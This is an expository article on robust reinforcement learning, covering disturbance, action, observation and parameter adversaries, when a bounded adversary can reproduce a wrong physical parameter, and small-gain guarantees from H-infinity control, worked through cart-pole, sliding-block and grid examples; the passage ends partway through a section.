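# Disturbance adversaries and real model uncertainty in robust reinforcement learning

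## Robust control problems and the adversaries used to pose them

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts on a system, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. For robots and aircraft, most of this training takes place in a simulator, because training on hardware is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. The simulator never matches the real machine exactly. For example, the machine may be slightly heavier or have more friction in its joints, and a controller that did well in simulation may fail on it.

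Robust reinforcement learning aims to train controllers that keep working when the simulator is wrong. One popular method adds a second learner, an adversary, that is rewarded when the controller fails. During training, the adversary may push the machine, tamper with the motor commands or falsify the sensor readings. Training against pushes may not help the controller when the machine turns out heavier than expected, and researchers disagree about how much help to expect.

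### The control problem and its robust version

Balancing a pole on a cart illustrates all the parts of the problem. The controller pushes the cart left or right along a straight track to keep the pole upright on its pivot. The *state* $s$ is the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The *action* $a$ is the push. A *policy* $\pi$, usually a neural network, maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. The *transition model* $P$ gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. For the cart, $P$ is the equations of motion with particular values for the masses, the friction and the length of the pole. The *nominal model* is the version of $P$ on which the policy trains before any perturbation.

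Each step brings a reward $r$, for example 1 for every step on which the pole stays up. The *return* is the expected total, with later rewards counting for less. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it as a discounted sum,

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the runs that $\pi$ and $P$ produce together, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1. States, actions, rewards and transition model together make up a *Markov decision process*. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest return under a single $P$. That policy may do badly under a model quite close to $P$, since the return depends on the transition probabilities in a complicated way.

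The robust version replaces the single model with an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{P}$, the collection of models against which the policy should hold up. For the cart it might contain every pole between 3 and 7 kilograms. The *worst-case return* of a policy is the lowest return it gets anywhere in the set, and the robust Markov decision process asks for the policy that makes this lowest value as high as possible:

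$$\sup_{\pi}\;\inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;R(\pi,P).$$

This formula is commonly read as a game between a player who chooses the policy and an opponent, sometimes called Nature, who chooses the model. In the basic version, Nature chooses once, before the first step, while the policy's actions can depend on everything that has happened so far.

It matters whether Nature fixes its choice in advance or can change it at every step, as a small example from Grand-Clément shows. An agent returns to the same starting point every second step and picks one of two actions. One leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, and Nature has settled in advance which is which. A policy without memory can do no better than toss a coin every time, which earns half of the maximum. A policy with memory can toss a coin the first time, see which state it reaches, and choose correctly from then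 on. At a discount factor of 0.9, the two policies return about 2.37 and 4.29, out of a possible 4.74. In principle, a policy with memory can also estimate the unknown mass of the cart's pole from a few seconds of motion, provided the mass stays constant. If the adversary instead applies a push that changes arbitrarily from step to step, the policy has no comparable constant to estimate.

In a second version of the problem, which *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) calls the dynamic model, the opponent chooses again at every step, after seeing the current state and action. Theorists usually assume *rectangularity*, meaning that the opponent's choice for one state and action does not limit its choice for another. Rectangular sets allow efficient step-by-step computation. Grand-Clément shows that without some such structure, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy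 can be NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast general method. But physical parameters are not rectangular. A pole that weighs 7 kilograms at the left end of the track weighs the same at the right end. Making the cart problem rectangular requires including poles that are heavy in some states and light in others, and the resulting set is harsher than any real pole.

### The zero-sum game

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, turned the opponent into a second neural network. At every step both networks see the state. The first, the protagonist, picks the controller's action $a^1$, the adversary picks its own action $a^2$, and the next state depends on both. The protagonist receives the reward $r$ and the adversary receives $-r$, so that whatever one gains the other loses, which is what makes the game *zero-sum*. With $\mu$ for the protagonist's policy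 and $\nu$ for the adversary's, the aim is

$$\max_{\mu}\;\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a^1_t,a^2_t)\right].$$

Training alternates between improving the protagonist for some iterations against a frozen adversary and improving the adversary against a frozen protagonist. The designer sets the difficulty by limiting the adversary's force. With no force, the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning, and with too much, the protagonist can never succeed and so has little to learn from.

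This game is closely related to the robust Markov decision process. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the exact correspondence. A robust problem whose uncertainty set is convex, compact and rectangular over states and actions is a zero-sum game in which the adversary sees the controller's action and then picks the transition probabilities. If the adversary must choose before seeing the action, the best policy may need to randomise. In code, the two cases differ in whether the adversary network receives the controller's action as an input. In Pinto and colleagues' version, it receives only the state.

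The correspondence holds for the solution of the game, but alternating training may not find that solution. Zouitine and colleagues warn that such gradient methods can settle at points where neither network improves further but which do not solve the max-min problem.

### Four kinds of adversary

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, describe the whole field with one formula, $\max_\pi\min_U J(\pi,U)$, where $J$ is the return and $U$ is whatever is uncertain. The *adversary's action space* defines how, and by how much, the adversary may change $U$. Let $f(s,a)$ be the nominal cart's next state, ignoring randomness.

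A **force adversary** adds a bounded external force $w$ at each step, so that the next state becomes $f(s,a,w)$. In Pinto and colleagues' cart-pole task, the adversary pushes on the centre of the pole in two dimensions, whereas the controller can only push the cart along its track. When the cart was still and the pole already leaned, the adversary learned to push the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, it learned to push the pole in the direction of travel, so that the cart had to speed up to keep the pole from falling.

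An **action adversary** changes the push that the controller's motor applies, so the cart receives $\tilde a$ instead of the push $a$ that the policy chose. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the two standard forms, in which the adversary's action either replaces the policy's with a fixed probability or is mixed with it. If the adversary has a tenth of the weight in the mixture and the motor can push with up to 10 newtons in either direction, a full push to the right shrinks at worst from 10 newtons to 8. The adversary's influence is bounded because it acts only through the motor and cannot push the pole directly. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), however, this restriction suits uncertainty about actions better than persistent disturbances of the dynamics.

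An **observation adversary** changes what the policy observes but not the physics. The policy chooses its action from a false state $\tilde s$, while the cart moves from the true state $s$, so the next state is $f(s,\pi(\tilde s))$. For example, a pole that leans two degrees to the left might appear upright. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that a false observation affects the future only if it changes the policy's action.

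A **parameter adversary** changes the equations of motion. It picks physical values $\theta$, such as the mass of the pole and the friction at the pivot, within given ranges, and the cart then moves according to $f_\theta(s,a)$. One such method, M2TD3 (Tanabe et al., 2022), alternates between updating a policy and updating an adversary that picks $\theta$. The designer must decide whether the adversary picks $\theta$ once per trial or again at every step, since only the first resembles a pole with an unknown but constant mass.

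*Domain randomisation* also varies the parameters, but it has no adversary. The simulator draws the mass and friction at random for each trial, and the policy learns to do well on average. Suppose that, with ten equally likely pole masses, policy A scores 1,000 on nine and 100 on the tenth, while policy B scores 800 on all ten. Domain randomisation favours A, which averages 910. A parameter adversary would always choose the tenth pole, so training against it favours B. Pinto and colleagues chose a worst-case method with this weakness of averages in mind. They mention in passing that an adversary could suddenly alter a mass or a friction coefficient, but the adversary in their experiments applied forces instead.

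### Modelling errors as forces

They used forces because nobody can list every parameter in which a simulator might differ from the world, and they wanted one kind of perturbation that could stand in for all these differences. They reasoned that "modeling errors can be viewed as extra forces/disturbances in the system". For example, if the ground is rougher at test time than in training, the difference amounts to additional friction forces at the points of contact, directed against the motion. They therefore hypothesized that a policy robust to all disturbances will also be robust to changes between training and test.

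The idea came from H-infinity control, a branch of control theory that designs controllers for the worst disturbance instead of for random noise. Morimoto and Doya applied it to reinforcement learning in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (journal version 2005). They argue that when a model is wrong, the real state drifts away from the predicted one, and this drift can be treated as the effect of a disturbance on a correct model. They therefore train an actor against a "disturber", whose force has no fixed limit but incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the disturbance. Their controller, trained on a 1-kilogram pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.01, also swung up a 3-kilogram pendulum with a coefficient of 0.3, which a standard controller failed to do.

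A change in the pendulum's friction is exactly equivalent to a disturbance torque. Friction appears in the equation of motion as a torque $-\mu\dot\theta$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $\dot\theta$ the angular velocity. Raising $\mu$ from 0.01 to 0.3 only adds a torque of $-0.29\,\dot\theta$, so an adversary applying that torque at the pivot would produce the same motion.

Morimoto and Doya note that a disturbance caused by a modelling error can be strongly correlated over time, so it cannot be treated as ordinary random noise. They also borrow a stability guarantee from control theory. If the controller keeps the amplification from disturbance to error at or below some number $g$, the system stays stable for every stable modelling error whose own amplification is below $1/g$, but the guarantee does not cover larger errors.

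Later papers often state the idea with fewer conditions. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) treats uncertainties as adversaries and says its method generalises better to disturbances outside the training distribution. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) describes adversaries that perturb actions, observations or dynamics, and presents all of them as ways to improve robustness to gaps between simulation and reality.

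### The opposing claim

A more modest reading of the same mathematics is that the game solves only the robust problem defined by its adversary's action space. This follows almost directly from the correspondence between robust problems and games. In the rectangular case, the uncertainty set "corresponds to the action set of the adversary" (*Beyond discounted returns*, 2023). Garrido-Merchán applies this point to Pinto-style training and argues that its end point is meaningful only if the adversary's actions match a rectangular uncertainty set.

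The two readings of the hypothesis of Pinto and colleagues differ over the word "all". No one trains against all disturbances, though a policy robust to all of them would perhaps be robust to every modelling error. The adversary on the cart applies forces at one point and up to a certain size, and these limits determine which errors it can imitate. The size limit alone can rule out an error. In the pendulum example, the extra pivot friction is 0.58 newton-metres at 2 radians per second, so an adversary limited to 0.5 newton-metres cannot reproduce it at that speed.

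Where the adversary applies its force also matters. Suppose the real track drags on the cart more than the simulated one. A sideways force on the centre of the pole can slow the cart by the right amount, but it also turns the pole about its pivot. A vertical force at the same point would have to cancel that rotation. Its leverage shrinks to zero as the pole approaches upright, so the force required grows without limit. A force adversary of this design therefore cannot reproduce the extra drag when the pole is nearly upright, which is where the controller keeps it most of the time.

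Training against pushes on the pole may still help on a sticky track. The opposing claim is about guarantees, whereas Pinto and colleagues also make a claim about how trained policies behave, which they support with tests at changed masses and frictions. A policy that has learned to keep the pole very close to upright under repeated pushes may have enough margin to tolerate errors that no push could reproduce. The guarantee doesn't cover those errors, so experiments are needed to determine whether the training helps with them.

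## When one perturbation can reproduce another

An adversary can reproduce the effect of a wrong parameter only if it can change the next state in the same way. Extra friction at a pendulum's pivot acts exactly like an added torque, but in a cart-pole system, no bounded push on the pole can reproduce the effect of extra drag on the cart.

### The residual of a changed parameter

The *residual* measures what a wrong parameter does in one step. It is the next state under the true parameters $\theta$ minus the next state under the nominal model, for the same state and action:

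$$\delta(s,a)=f_\theta(s,a)-f(s,a).$$

Das and Burdick (2024), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions using Uncertainty Estimation with Application to Mobile Robots*, write the continuous-time version for systems of the form $\dot x=F(x)+g(x)u$, where $x$ is the state, $\dot x$ its rate of change and $u$ the command. With hats for the nominal model, the residual is

$$\Delta(x,u)=\big(F(x)-\hat F(x)\big)+\big(g(x)-\hat g(x)\big)u.$$

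An error in the friction changes only $F$, so the residual it causes does not depend on the command. An error in the mass also changes $g$, and the residual from that change grows with the command.

Take a block of mass $m$ that slides without friction along a line while a command $u$ pushes it. Its acceleration is $u/m$. If the mass is really $m'$, the acceleration is $u/m'$. An added force $w$ gives the nominal block the same acceleration when $(u+w)/m=u/m'$, which means

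$$w=\left(\frac{m}{m'}-1\right)u.$$

For example, a 10-newton command accelerates a 1-kilogram block at 10 m/s² and a 1.25-kilogram block at 8 m/s². A 2-newton push against the command reduces the lighter block's acceleration to 8 m/s² as well.

The same rearrangement works for a robot with many joints. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) splits each term of the equations of motion into a nominal part and a deviation, then moves all the deviations to one side. The result is the nominal robot with an extra joint torque that combines the errors in inertia, gravity, ground contact and motors. The paper writes this torque as a function of the robot's state. However, the inertia error multiplies the acceleration, which depends on the commanded torque, so the extra torque also depends on the command, as it does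 for the block.

### The coverage result

Suppose that in state $s$ the adversary can shift the next state by any amount in a set $W(s)$, so that the next state in the game is $f(s,a)+w$ with $w$ in $W(s)$. Zouitine and colleagues group force and action adversaries together in this way, as a nominal model plus a shift. *Coverage* holds for a policy $\pi$ if

$$\delta(s,\pi(s))\in W(s)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ that } \pi \text{ reaches under the true model.}$$

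When coverage holds, the policy's worst-case return in the game is a lower bound on its return under the changed parameter:

$$\min_{\nu}R(\pi,\nu)\;\le\;R(\pi,f_\theta),$$

where $\nu$ ranges over all the adversaries that the limits allow.

To prove this, take a deterministic policy and deterministic dynamics, and start the game and the true system in the same state. Let one particular adversary, $\nu^*$, apply $w=\delta(s,\pi(s))$ in every state that the policy reaches under the true model. Coverage permits this. The next state in the game is then

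$$f(s,\pi(s))+\big[f_\theta(s,\pi(s))-f(s,\pi(s))\big]=f_\theta(s,\pi(s)),$$

which is the true next state. The two systems therefore agree after one step, and by the same argument after every later step. They collect the same rewards, so $R(\pi,\nu^*)=R(\pi,f_\theta)$. The worst adversary leaves the policy with at most what $\nu^*$ leaves it, and the inequality follows.

The proof assumes that the reward does not depend directly on the adversary's push. If the dynamics are random, the adversary has to reproduce the whole distribution of next states. If it can reproduce every model in an uncertainty set, the bound holds for all of them, including the worst.

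Coverage depends on the policy as well as the adversary. A policy that pushes the block gently produces small residuals, while a forceful policy may produce residuals beyond the adversary's limit. Training changes the policy, so a designer has to check coverage on the final one. The bound is the policy's minimum score over all permitted adversaries, but training produces only one adversary network, which may not be the worst. The policy's score against that network can be higher than the true minimum, in which case it is not a guaranteed lower bound.

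Cha and colleagues state a similar condition for domain randomisation, writing that successful transfer requires the real robot's torque error to be among those the simulator's parameters can generate. "Requires" is too strong, because a policy can succeed without coverage. When coverage fails, the proof no longer establishes whether the return under the changed parameter falls below the game's worst case. For example, doubling the block's mass has the effect of a 5-newton push at full command, which is more than a 2-newton adversary can apply. Yet a controller that acts like a spring and a damper still brings the block to rest at its target, whatever the block weighs. In the experiments in *Taming the Adversary*, training against forces also helped with mass mismatch, most clearly on a double pendulum.

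### How much mass error two adversaries cover

Suppose the commands on the block range up to 10 newtons in either direction, and a force adversary can push with up to 2 newtons. At full command, the adversary can cover the change in mass only if $10\,|m/m'-1|\le 2$, so $m/m'$ must lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The adversary therefore covers values of $m'/m$ from 0.83 to 1.25, which means the block can be up to 17% lighter or 25% heavier. The range is uneven because acceleration depends on the reciprocal of the mass.

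An action adversary covers a different range. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define the *noisy* action-robust problem, in which the system executes

$$(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,\bar a.$$

Here $a$ is the policy's action, $\bar a$ is any legal action the adversary chooses, and $\alpha$ is the adversary's share. As on the cart, $\alpha=0.1$ leaves between 8 and 10 newtons of a full 10-newton command. To behave like a block of mass $m'$, the nominal block of mass $m$ must receive $10\,m/m'$ newtons. The adversary can therefore imitate any mass up to 25% above the nominal one. Imitating a lighter block would take more than 10 newtons, which is impossible because no mixture of two legal commands exceeds 10 newtons.

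Policies that use smaller commands leave both adversaries more room. The table gives the range of $m'/m$ that each adversary covers.

| Largest command the policy uses | Force adversary, 2 N | Action adversary, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 N | 0.83 to 1.25 | 1.00 to 1.25 |
| 5 N | 0.71 to 1.67 | 0.91 to 1.43 |
| 2 N | 0.50 and above | 0.71 to 2.50 |

Tessler and colleagues associate the noisy problem with a robot that is heavier or lighter than expected, and they also tested changed masses. For the block, that association is exact in both directions only if the policy leaves part of its command range unused.

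### Four ways to lose coverage

An adversary may push hard enough but in the wrong direction. Control engineers call a modelling error *matched* if the controller's own inputs could produce it, and *unmatched* if they could not. Sinha, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation*, define this for systems in which the command $u$ enters the next state as $Bu$, with a fixed matrix $B$. The error is matched if, in every state, some $u$ makes $Bu$ equal to it. Das and Burdick split any residual into the two parts by projection:

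$$\Delta_{\text{matched}}=\hat g\hat g^{\dagger}\Delta,\qquad \Delta_{\text{unmatched}}=(I-\hat g\hat g^{\dagger})\Delta,$$

where $\hat g^{\dagger}$, the pseudo-inverse of $\hat g$, finds the command whose effect comes closest to $\Delta$.

They tested their controller on a tracked robot on a slope, where slipping causes both matched and unmatched errors. The robot can drive forwards and turn, but it cannot drive sideways. Suppose it slips by 0.1 m/s forwards and 0.2 m/s to the side. The forward slip is matched and the sideways slip is unmatched. An action adversary works through the same tracks, so it can reproduce only the forward slip. An observation adversary has the same restriction because it acts only through the policy's choice of command. A force adversary does not have to act through the tracks, so if it can push the robot sideways, it can reproduce an error that is unmatched for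 the controller.

Sinha and colleagues note that unmatched errors affect many practical machines, including cars and quadrotors. Walking robots have the same problem. No motor directly drives the position or orientation of a humanoid's trunk, so joint torques cannot always reproduce an error in either. Cha and colleagues train with perturbing forces on the body as well as joint torques.

Coverage also fails when the adversary pushes in the right direction but its force limit is too small. Imitating a block that is 50% heavier takes an opposing push of 3.3 newtons at full command, which a 2-newton adversary cannot supply. Designers often set the limit for reasons unrelated to any expected error. *UACER* (2025), a method for training against force adversaries, caps the force separately in each simulated task to keep the policy from collapsing. Such a cap reflects how much force the policy can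 learn under and may have little to do with the likely error in the simulated masses.

Sometimes the adversary lacks the information it needs to reproduce a model error. The residual of a wrong mass depends on the command, but the adversary in *UACER* sees only the state. It can in principle learn which command follows from each state if the policy is deterministic, but not if the policy randomises. Suppose the policy chooses at random between pushing a block forwards and backwards with 10 newtons. To imitate a block that is 25% heavier, the adversary would have to push with 2 newtons against the command, and it cannot tell from the state which direction that is. *LiRA* (2024) deliberately withholds the agent's action from its adversary, because an adversary that sees the action before deciding can easily interfere with it, and the method aims for only moderate robustness.

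Delay raises the same problem. A delayed motor executes an earlier command, so the residual depends on a past command that cannot be inferred from the current position and velocity. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) trains against multiplicative errors, which scale every action in an episode by a fixed factor. Scaling the block's command by 0.8 has exactly the same effect as making the block 25% heavier, and a factor above 1 is equivalent to a lighter block, provided the simulator allows commands above the usual limit. But the paper lists delay and actuator saturation among the effects that its framework cannot handle without reformulation. The perturbation network of Cha and colleagues takes the previous action and the foot contacts among its inputs, so it has some of the signals that an ordinary force adversary lacks.

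The last way to lose coverage is to give the adversary a fixed limit when the real error grows. Suppose the real block meets an extra drag of 0.5 newtons for every metre per second of speed. A 2-newton adversary covers this error only up to 4 m/s. Raising the limit to 5 newtons extends coverage to 10 m/s, but it also lets the adversary apply 5 newtons at 0.5 m/s, where the real drag error is only 0.25 newtons. A limit proportional to speed would fit the error at both speeds, just as a limit proportional to the command would fit a wrong mass. Das and Burdick similarly criticize safety methods that put one constant bound on everything the model leaves out. They say the bound is hard to tune and usually makes the controller more cautious than it needs to be.

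### Adversaries with too much freedom

Coverage requires only that the adversary can reproduce the error. If the adversary can do much more, it still gives a valid lower bound, but the bound may be far too low, and a policy trained against it may give up performance to guard against things that cannot happen.

Suppose a program pushes a 1-kilogram block forwards with 10 newtons for one second and then brakes with 10 newtons for one second. The block comes to rest after 10 metres. A 1.25-kilogram block would come to rest after 8 metres, and a 0.83-kilogram block after 12. The mass changes the distance, but the block always ends at rest because a constant mass affects speeding up and braking equally. Now suppose an adversary also pushes the 1-kilogram block forwards with 2 newtons throughout. The net force is 12 newtons forwards in the first second and 8 newtons backwards in the next. After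 two seconds the block has travelled 14 metres and is still moving at 4 m/s.

The adversary makes the block behave as if it were light while speeding up and heavy while braking, which no constant mass can do. It also misleads a policy that estimates the mass as it goes. An acceleration of 12 m/s² would normally mean that the block is light and can stop from 12 m/s in 6 metres. Against this adversary the policy needs 9 metres, so it has to brake earlier than it would for any real mass that matched its observations. The adversary differs even more from a wrong mass when the commanded force is small. With no command, a wrong mass has no effect, but the adversary can still push a resting block. If the command is 1 newton, the adversary can make the block accelerate backwards, which would require a negative mass.

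The same fault appears in predictive control, where a controller plans ahead with a model. Sinha and colleagues describe methods that combine a state-dependent error and random noise into one bounded disturbance. The controller must then prepare for every value of the error in every state, even though the real error takes only one value in each. They find that this often makes the controllers overly conservative or fragile.

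*Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies* (Lutter, Belousov and colleagues, 2021) defines four adversaries, which perturb the state, action, observation and parameters. The state adversary adds a vector directly to $\dot x$, so with a large enough limit it can reproduce whatever the action and parameter adversaries do. Lutter and colleagues considered using a single adversary for everything but kept the four separate. They argue that a single adversary with a large set of options would lose the structure of the gap between simulation and reality, and that the resulting policy would be too conservative.

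One remedy is to hold the error constant. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), methods that perturb physical parameters typically keep them fixed within each episode, and other methods limit how fast the adversary may change them. Cha and colleagues apply the same idea to torques, using random perturbations instead of an adversary. They draw the perturbation network's weights once per episode, so the torque varies with the robot's state but follows the same rule throughout the episode. A real modelling error behaves similarly, because the same robot in the same state with the same command has the same error each time.

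### The set implied by an action adversary

The uncertainty set behind an adversary can sometimes be written down exactly. Tessler and colleagues prove that the *probabilistic* action-robust problem, in which the adversary's action replaces the policy's with probability $\alpha$, is a robust Markov decision process with a particular uncertainty set.

The proof first writes the problem as a zero-sum game. When the policy picks $a$ and the adversary picks $b$, the next state follows the nominal probabilities for $b$ with probability $\alpha$ and those for $a$ otherwise. The game mixes the rewards in the same proportions. An adversary policy $\bar\pi$ picks $b$ in each state, possibly at random. Let $P^{\bar\pi}(s'\mid s)$ be the transition probabilities that result when $\bar\pi$ alone controls the system. Each adversary policy then gives the agent one transition model to face, and together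 these models form the set

$$\mathcal P_\alpha=\{(1-\alpha)P+\alpha P^{\bar\pi}:\ \bar\pi\ \text{any adversary policy}\}.$$

Choosing $\bar\pi$ and choosing a model from $\mathcal P_\alpha$ are the same decision, so both problems give every policy the same worst-case return and have the same best policy. The set $\mathcal P_\alpha$ is convex because a mixture of two adversary policies is again an adversary policy. It is rectangular over states because the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another. The same $\bar\pi$ must determine both rewards and transitions, because an opponent that could pair the reward of one action with the transitions of another would be stronger than the adversary in the game.

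Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, give an equation for the best worst-case value of a state. Leaving out the time index and writing $\alpha$ for their $\rho$, it is

$$V(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a Q(s,a)+\alpha\min_b Q(s,b),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of executing $a$ now and then continuing under the same worst-case game. The agent's choice and the adversary's choice appear in separate terms, so the agent has nothing to gain from randomising. In the noisy problem, the system executes a blend of the two actions, and the best choice of $a$ can depend on $\bar a$. Tessler and colleagues show that the best policy there may need to randomise.

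The probabilistic set does not contain the heavier block. At full command with $\alpha=0.1$, an adversary that always chooses full reverse lowers the average force to 8 newtons, the force that would imitate a 25% heavier block. But on any single step the block receives 10 newtons either forwards or backwards, never 8. Tessler and colleagues therefore associate the probabilistic problem with sudden pushes rather than with a wrong mass.

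A small grid example shows a larger omission. An agent can move east or west. The goal is in the next cell to the east, and moving west hits a wall and leaves the agent in place. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Suppose the agent's policy is always to move east, with $\alpha=0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.9. The worst adversary always moves west, so the policy's return $v$ satisfies $v=0.9+0.1\times0.9\,v$, which gives about 0.99.

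Now suppose that, instead of an adversary, a crosswind from the north blows the agent into a pit to the south with probability 0.05, for a reward of −10. The policy's return is $0.95\times1-0.05\times10=0.45$, less than half of the game's worst case. Neither action moves the agent south, so the pit has probability zero under every model in $\mathcal P_\alpha$, whatever the value of $\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$ the game's worst case falls to 0, which is below 0.45, but only because the adversary keeps the agent away from the goal. If the pit's reward were −100, the return in the wind would be −4.05 and the bound would fail again.

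Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They see a major advantage in having the designer choose only $\alpha$ instead of specifying an uncertainty set, but add that "this benefit is also a restriction", because the approach cannot handle every kind of worst-case perturbation.

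## What control theory shows about disturbances and wrong parameters

A controller can handle disturbances as well as possible and still tolerate very little error in a parameter, even when the system's state is a single number.

### One state and one uncertain number

Let $x$ be a cart's distance from its target, and let $u$ be the move that the controller commands at each step. The next distance is

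$$x'=x+\beta u+w,\qquad |w|\le W.$$

The adversary chooses the push $w$. The number $\beta$ is how far the cart really moves for each unit commanded. Its nominal value is 1, and if the wheels are 20% larger than the controller assumes, it is 1.2. The controller takes back a fixed fraction of the distance, $u=-kx$, so

$$x'=(1-\beta k)\,x+w.$$

If the nominal cart starts at its target, how far the adversary can push it depends on $k$. For $k$ between 0 and 1, the best attack is to keep pushing in the same direction. The distance then approaches $W/k$, where the controller removes $W$ at each step and the adversary adds it back. For $k$ between 1 and 2, the cart overshoots the target, the adversary pushes in the direction of each overshoot, and the distance approaches $W/(2-k)$. The limit is smallest at $k=1$, where it equals $W$. No other policy, linear or not, can guarantee a smaller distance,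 because the adversary can always choose the sign of $w$ that leaves the cart at least $W$ from the target.

The force limit $W$ only scales the result, so $k=1$ is best whatever the size of $W$. Training against a stronger adversary would therefore give the same controller.

When the real $\beta$ differs from 1, the cart returns to its target only if $|1-\beta k|<1$, which means $0<\beta<2/k$. With $k=1$, stability ends at $\beta=2$, where each move carries the cart to the same distance on the other side of the target. With $k=0.2$, which scores five times worse in the game, stability lasts until $\beta=10$. The table gives the largest distance that pushes of up to $W$ can cause.

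| True β | k = 1 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2W | 4W | 10W |
| 1 (nominal) | W | 2W | 5W |
| 1.5 | 2W | 1.3W | 3.3W |
| 2.5 | unlimited | 1.3W | 2W |
| 5 | unlimited | unlimited | W |
| 9 | unlimited | unlimited | 5W |

The gentle controller does worse if the wheels turn out smaller than expected, letting the cart stray five times as far as $k=1$ does. A designer who expects $\beta$ to lie between 0.5 and 3.5 could let an adversary choose both the pushes and a value of $\beta$ in that range. The best controller is then $k=0.5$, which keeps the cart within $4W$ over the whole range, while $k=1$ has no finite worst case.

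The coverage result explains part of this table. A wrong $\beta$ adds a residual of $(\beta-1)u$. For any $k$ between 0 and 1, a nominal cart that starts within $W/k$ of the target stays within that distance, so the command never exceeds $W$. The residual is then at most $|\beta-1|W$, so the adversary can reproduce it for every $\beta$ from 0 to 2. A cart with any $\beta$ in this range therefore also stays within $W/k$ of the target if there are no further pushes.

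This argument gives the exact stability limit for $k=1$, but a limit that is far too low for $k=0.2$. If a cart with $k=0.2$ and $\beta=9$ starts $5W$ from its target, the controller commands a move of $W$ and the cart moves $9W$, so the residual is eight times what the adversary can apply. The cart still settles, landing first $4W$ away on the other side and then $3.2W$ away on the original side. Coverage is therefore sufficient for the bound but not necessary, and here it misses most of the tolerance of the controller with $k=0.2$.

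### Charging the adversary for energy

The best theoretical case for disturbance games comes from H-infinity control. As in Morimoto and Doya's method, the adversary faces no hard limit but pays for the energy of its push, where the energy of a signal is the sum of its squares over time. The designer picks an output $z$, made up of whatever signals should stay small, and a number $g$. The controller tries to minimise, and the adversary to maximise,

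$$\sum_t\left(z_t^2-g^2w_t^2\right).$$

If the controller can hold this sum at or below zero against every $w$, starting from rest, then the energy of $z$ is never more than $g^2$ times the energy of $w$. The smallest $g$ for which this works is the *gain* from $w$ to $z$. *Taming the Adversary* gives its square as a worst-case ratio,

$$\|T\|_\infty^2=\sup_{w\ne0}\frac{\sum_t z_t^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}.$$

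The stability guarantee that Morimoto and Doya borrowed is the *small-gain theorem*, and it has a short proof. Let the model error take in $z$ and return an extra disturbance $\Delta(z)$, and let $\varepsilon$ be a bound on its gain. Let $d$ be any real push from outside. Write $\|z\|$ for the square root of the energy of $z$ over the first $T$ steps, and let $c$ stand for the effect of the starting state. Then $w=\Delta(z)+d$, and

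$$\|z\|\le g\|w\|+c\le g\varepsilon\|z\|+g\|d\|+c.$$

When $g\varepsilon<1$, moving the first term on the right to the left gives

$$\|z\|\le\frac{g\|d\|+c}{1-g\varepsilon}.$$

If the disturbance has finite total energy, the right-hand side stays bounded as $T$ grows. So $z$ also has finite energy and must decay to zero.

The proof uses only the gain of $\Delta$, so the error may be nonlinear, change over time or depend on the past, as the error from an unmodelled delay does. For small enough errors, the theorem gives something close to what Pinto and colleagues hoped to achieve with a single kind of perturbation.

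The guarantee depends on the choice of $z$, which must contain the signals that drive the error. A wrong $\beta$ produces the disturbance $(\beta-1)u$, so $z$ must include $u$. A bound on $x$ alone limits how far the cart can stray but not the size of the commands, unless the designer separately accounts for the controller's gain.

For the cart with $k$ between 0 and 1, the worst disturbance per unit of energy is a long, constant push, and the gain from $w$ to $x$ is $1/k$. The command is $k$ times as large as $x$, so the gain from $w$ to $u$ is $k\cdot(1/k)=1$ for every $k$ in this range. The theorem therefore guarantees stability when $|\beta-1|<1$, or $\beta$ is between 0 and 2. This is the whole stable range for $k=1$ and a fifth of the stable range for $k=0.2$.

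The shortfall arises because the theorem uses only the size of $\beta-1$ and ignores its sign. At $\beta=0$ the wheels do not move the cart, so no controller can bring it back. This failure is 1 away from the nominal value, so no controller can have a certified range wider than 1 on either side. The gentle controller's extra tolerance lies entirely above the nominal value, and the certified range does not include it. Every $k$ between 0 and 1 has the same gain from $w$ to $u$, so a game played with $z=u$ gives no reason to prefer $k=0.2$ over $k=1$.

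With $z=x$ the game does have a preference, and for some errors it is the right one. Imagine a track that slopes away from the target on both sides, so that the cart rolls outwards by an extra fraction $a$ of its distance at each step:

$$x'=(1+a)x+u+w.$$

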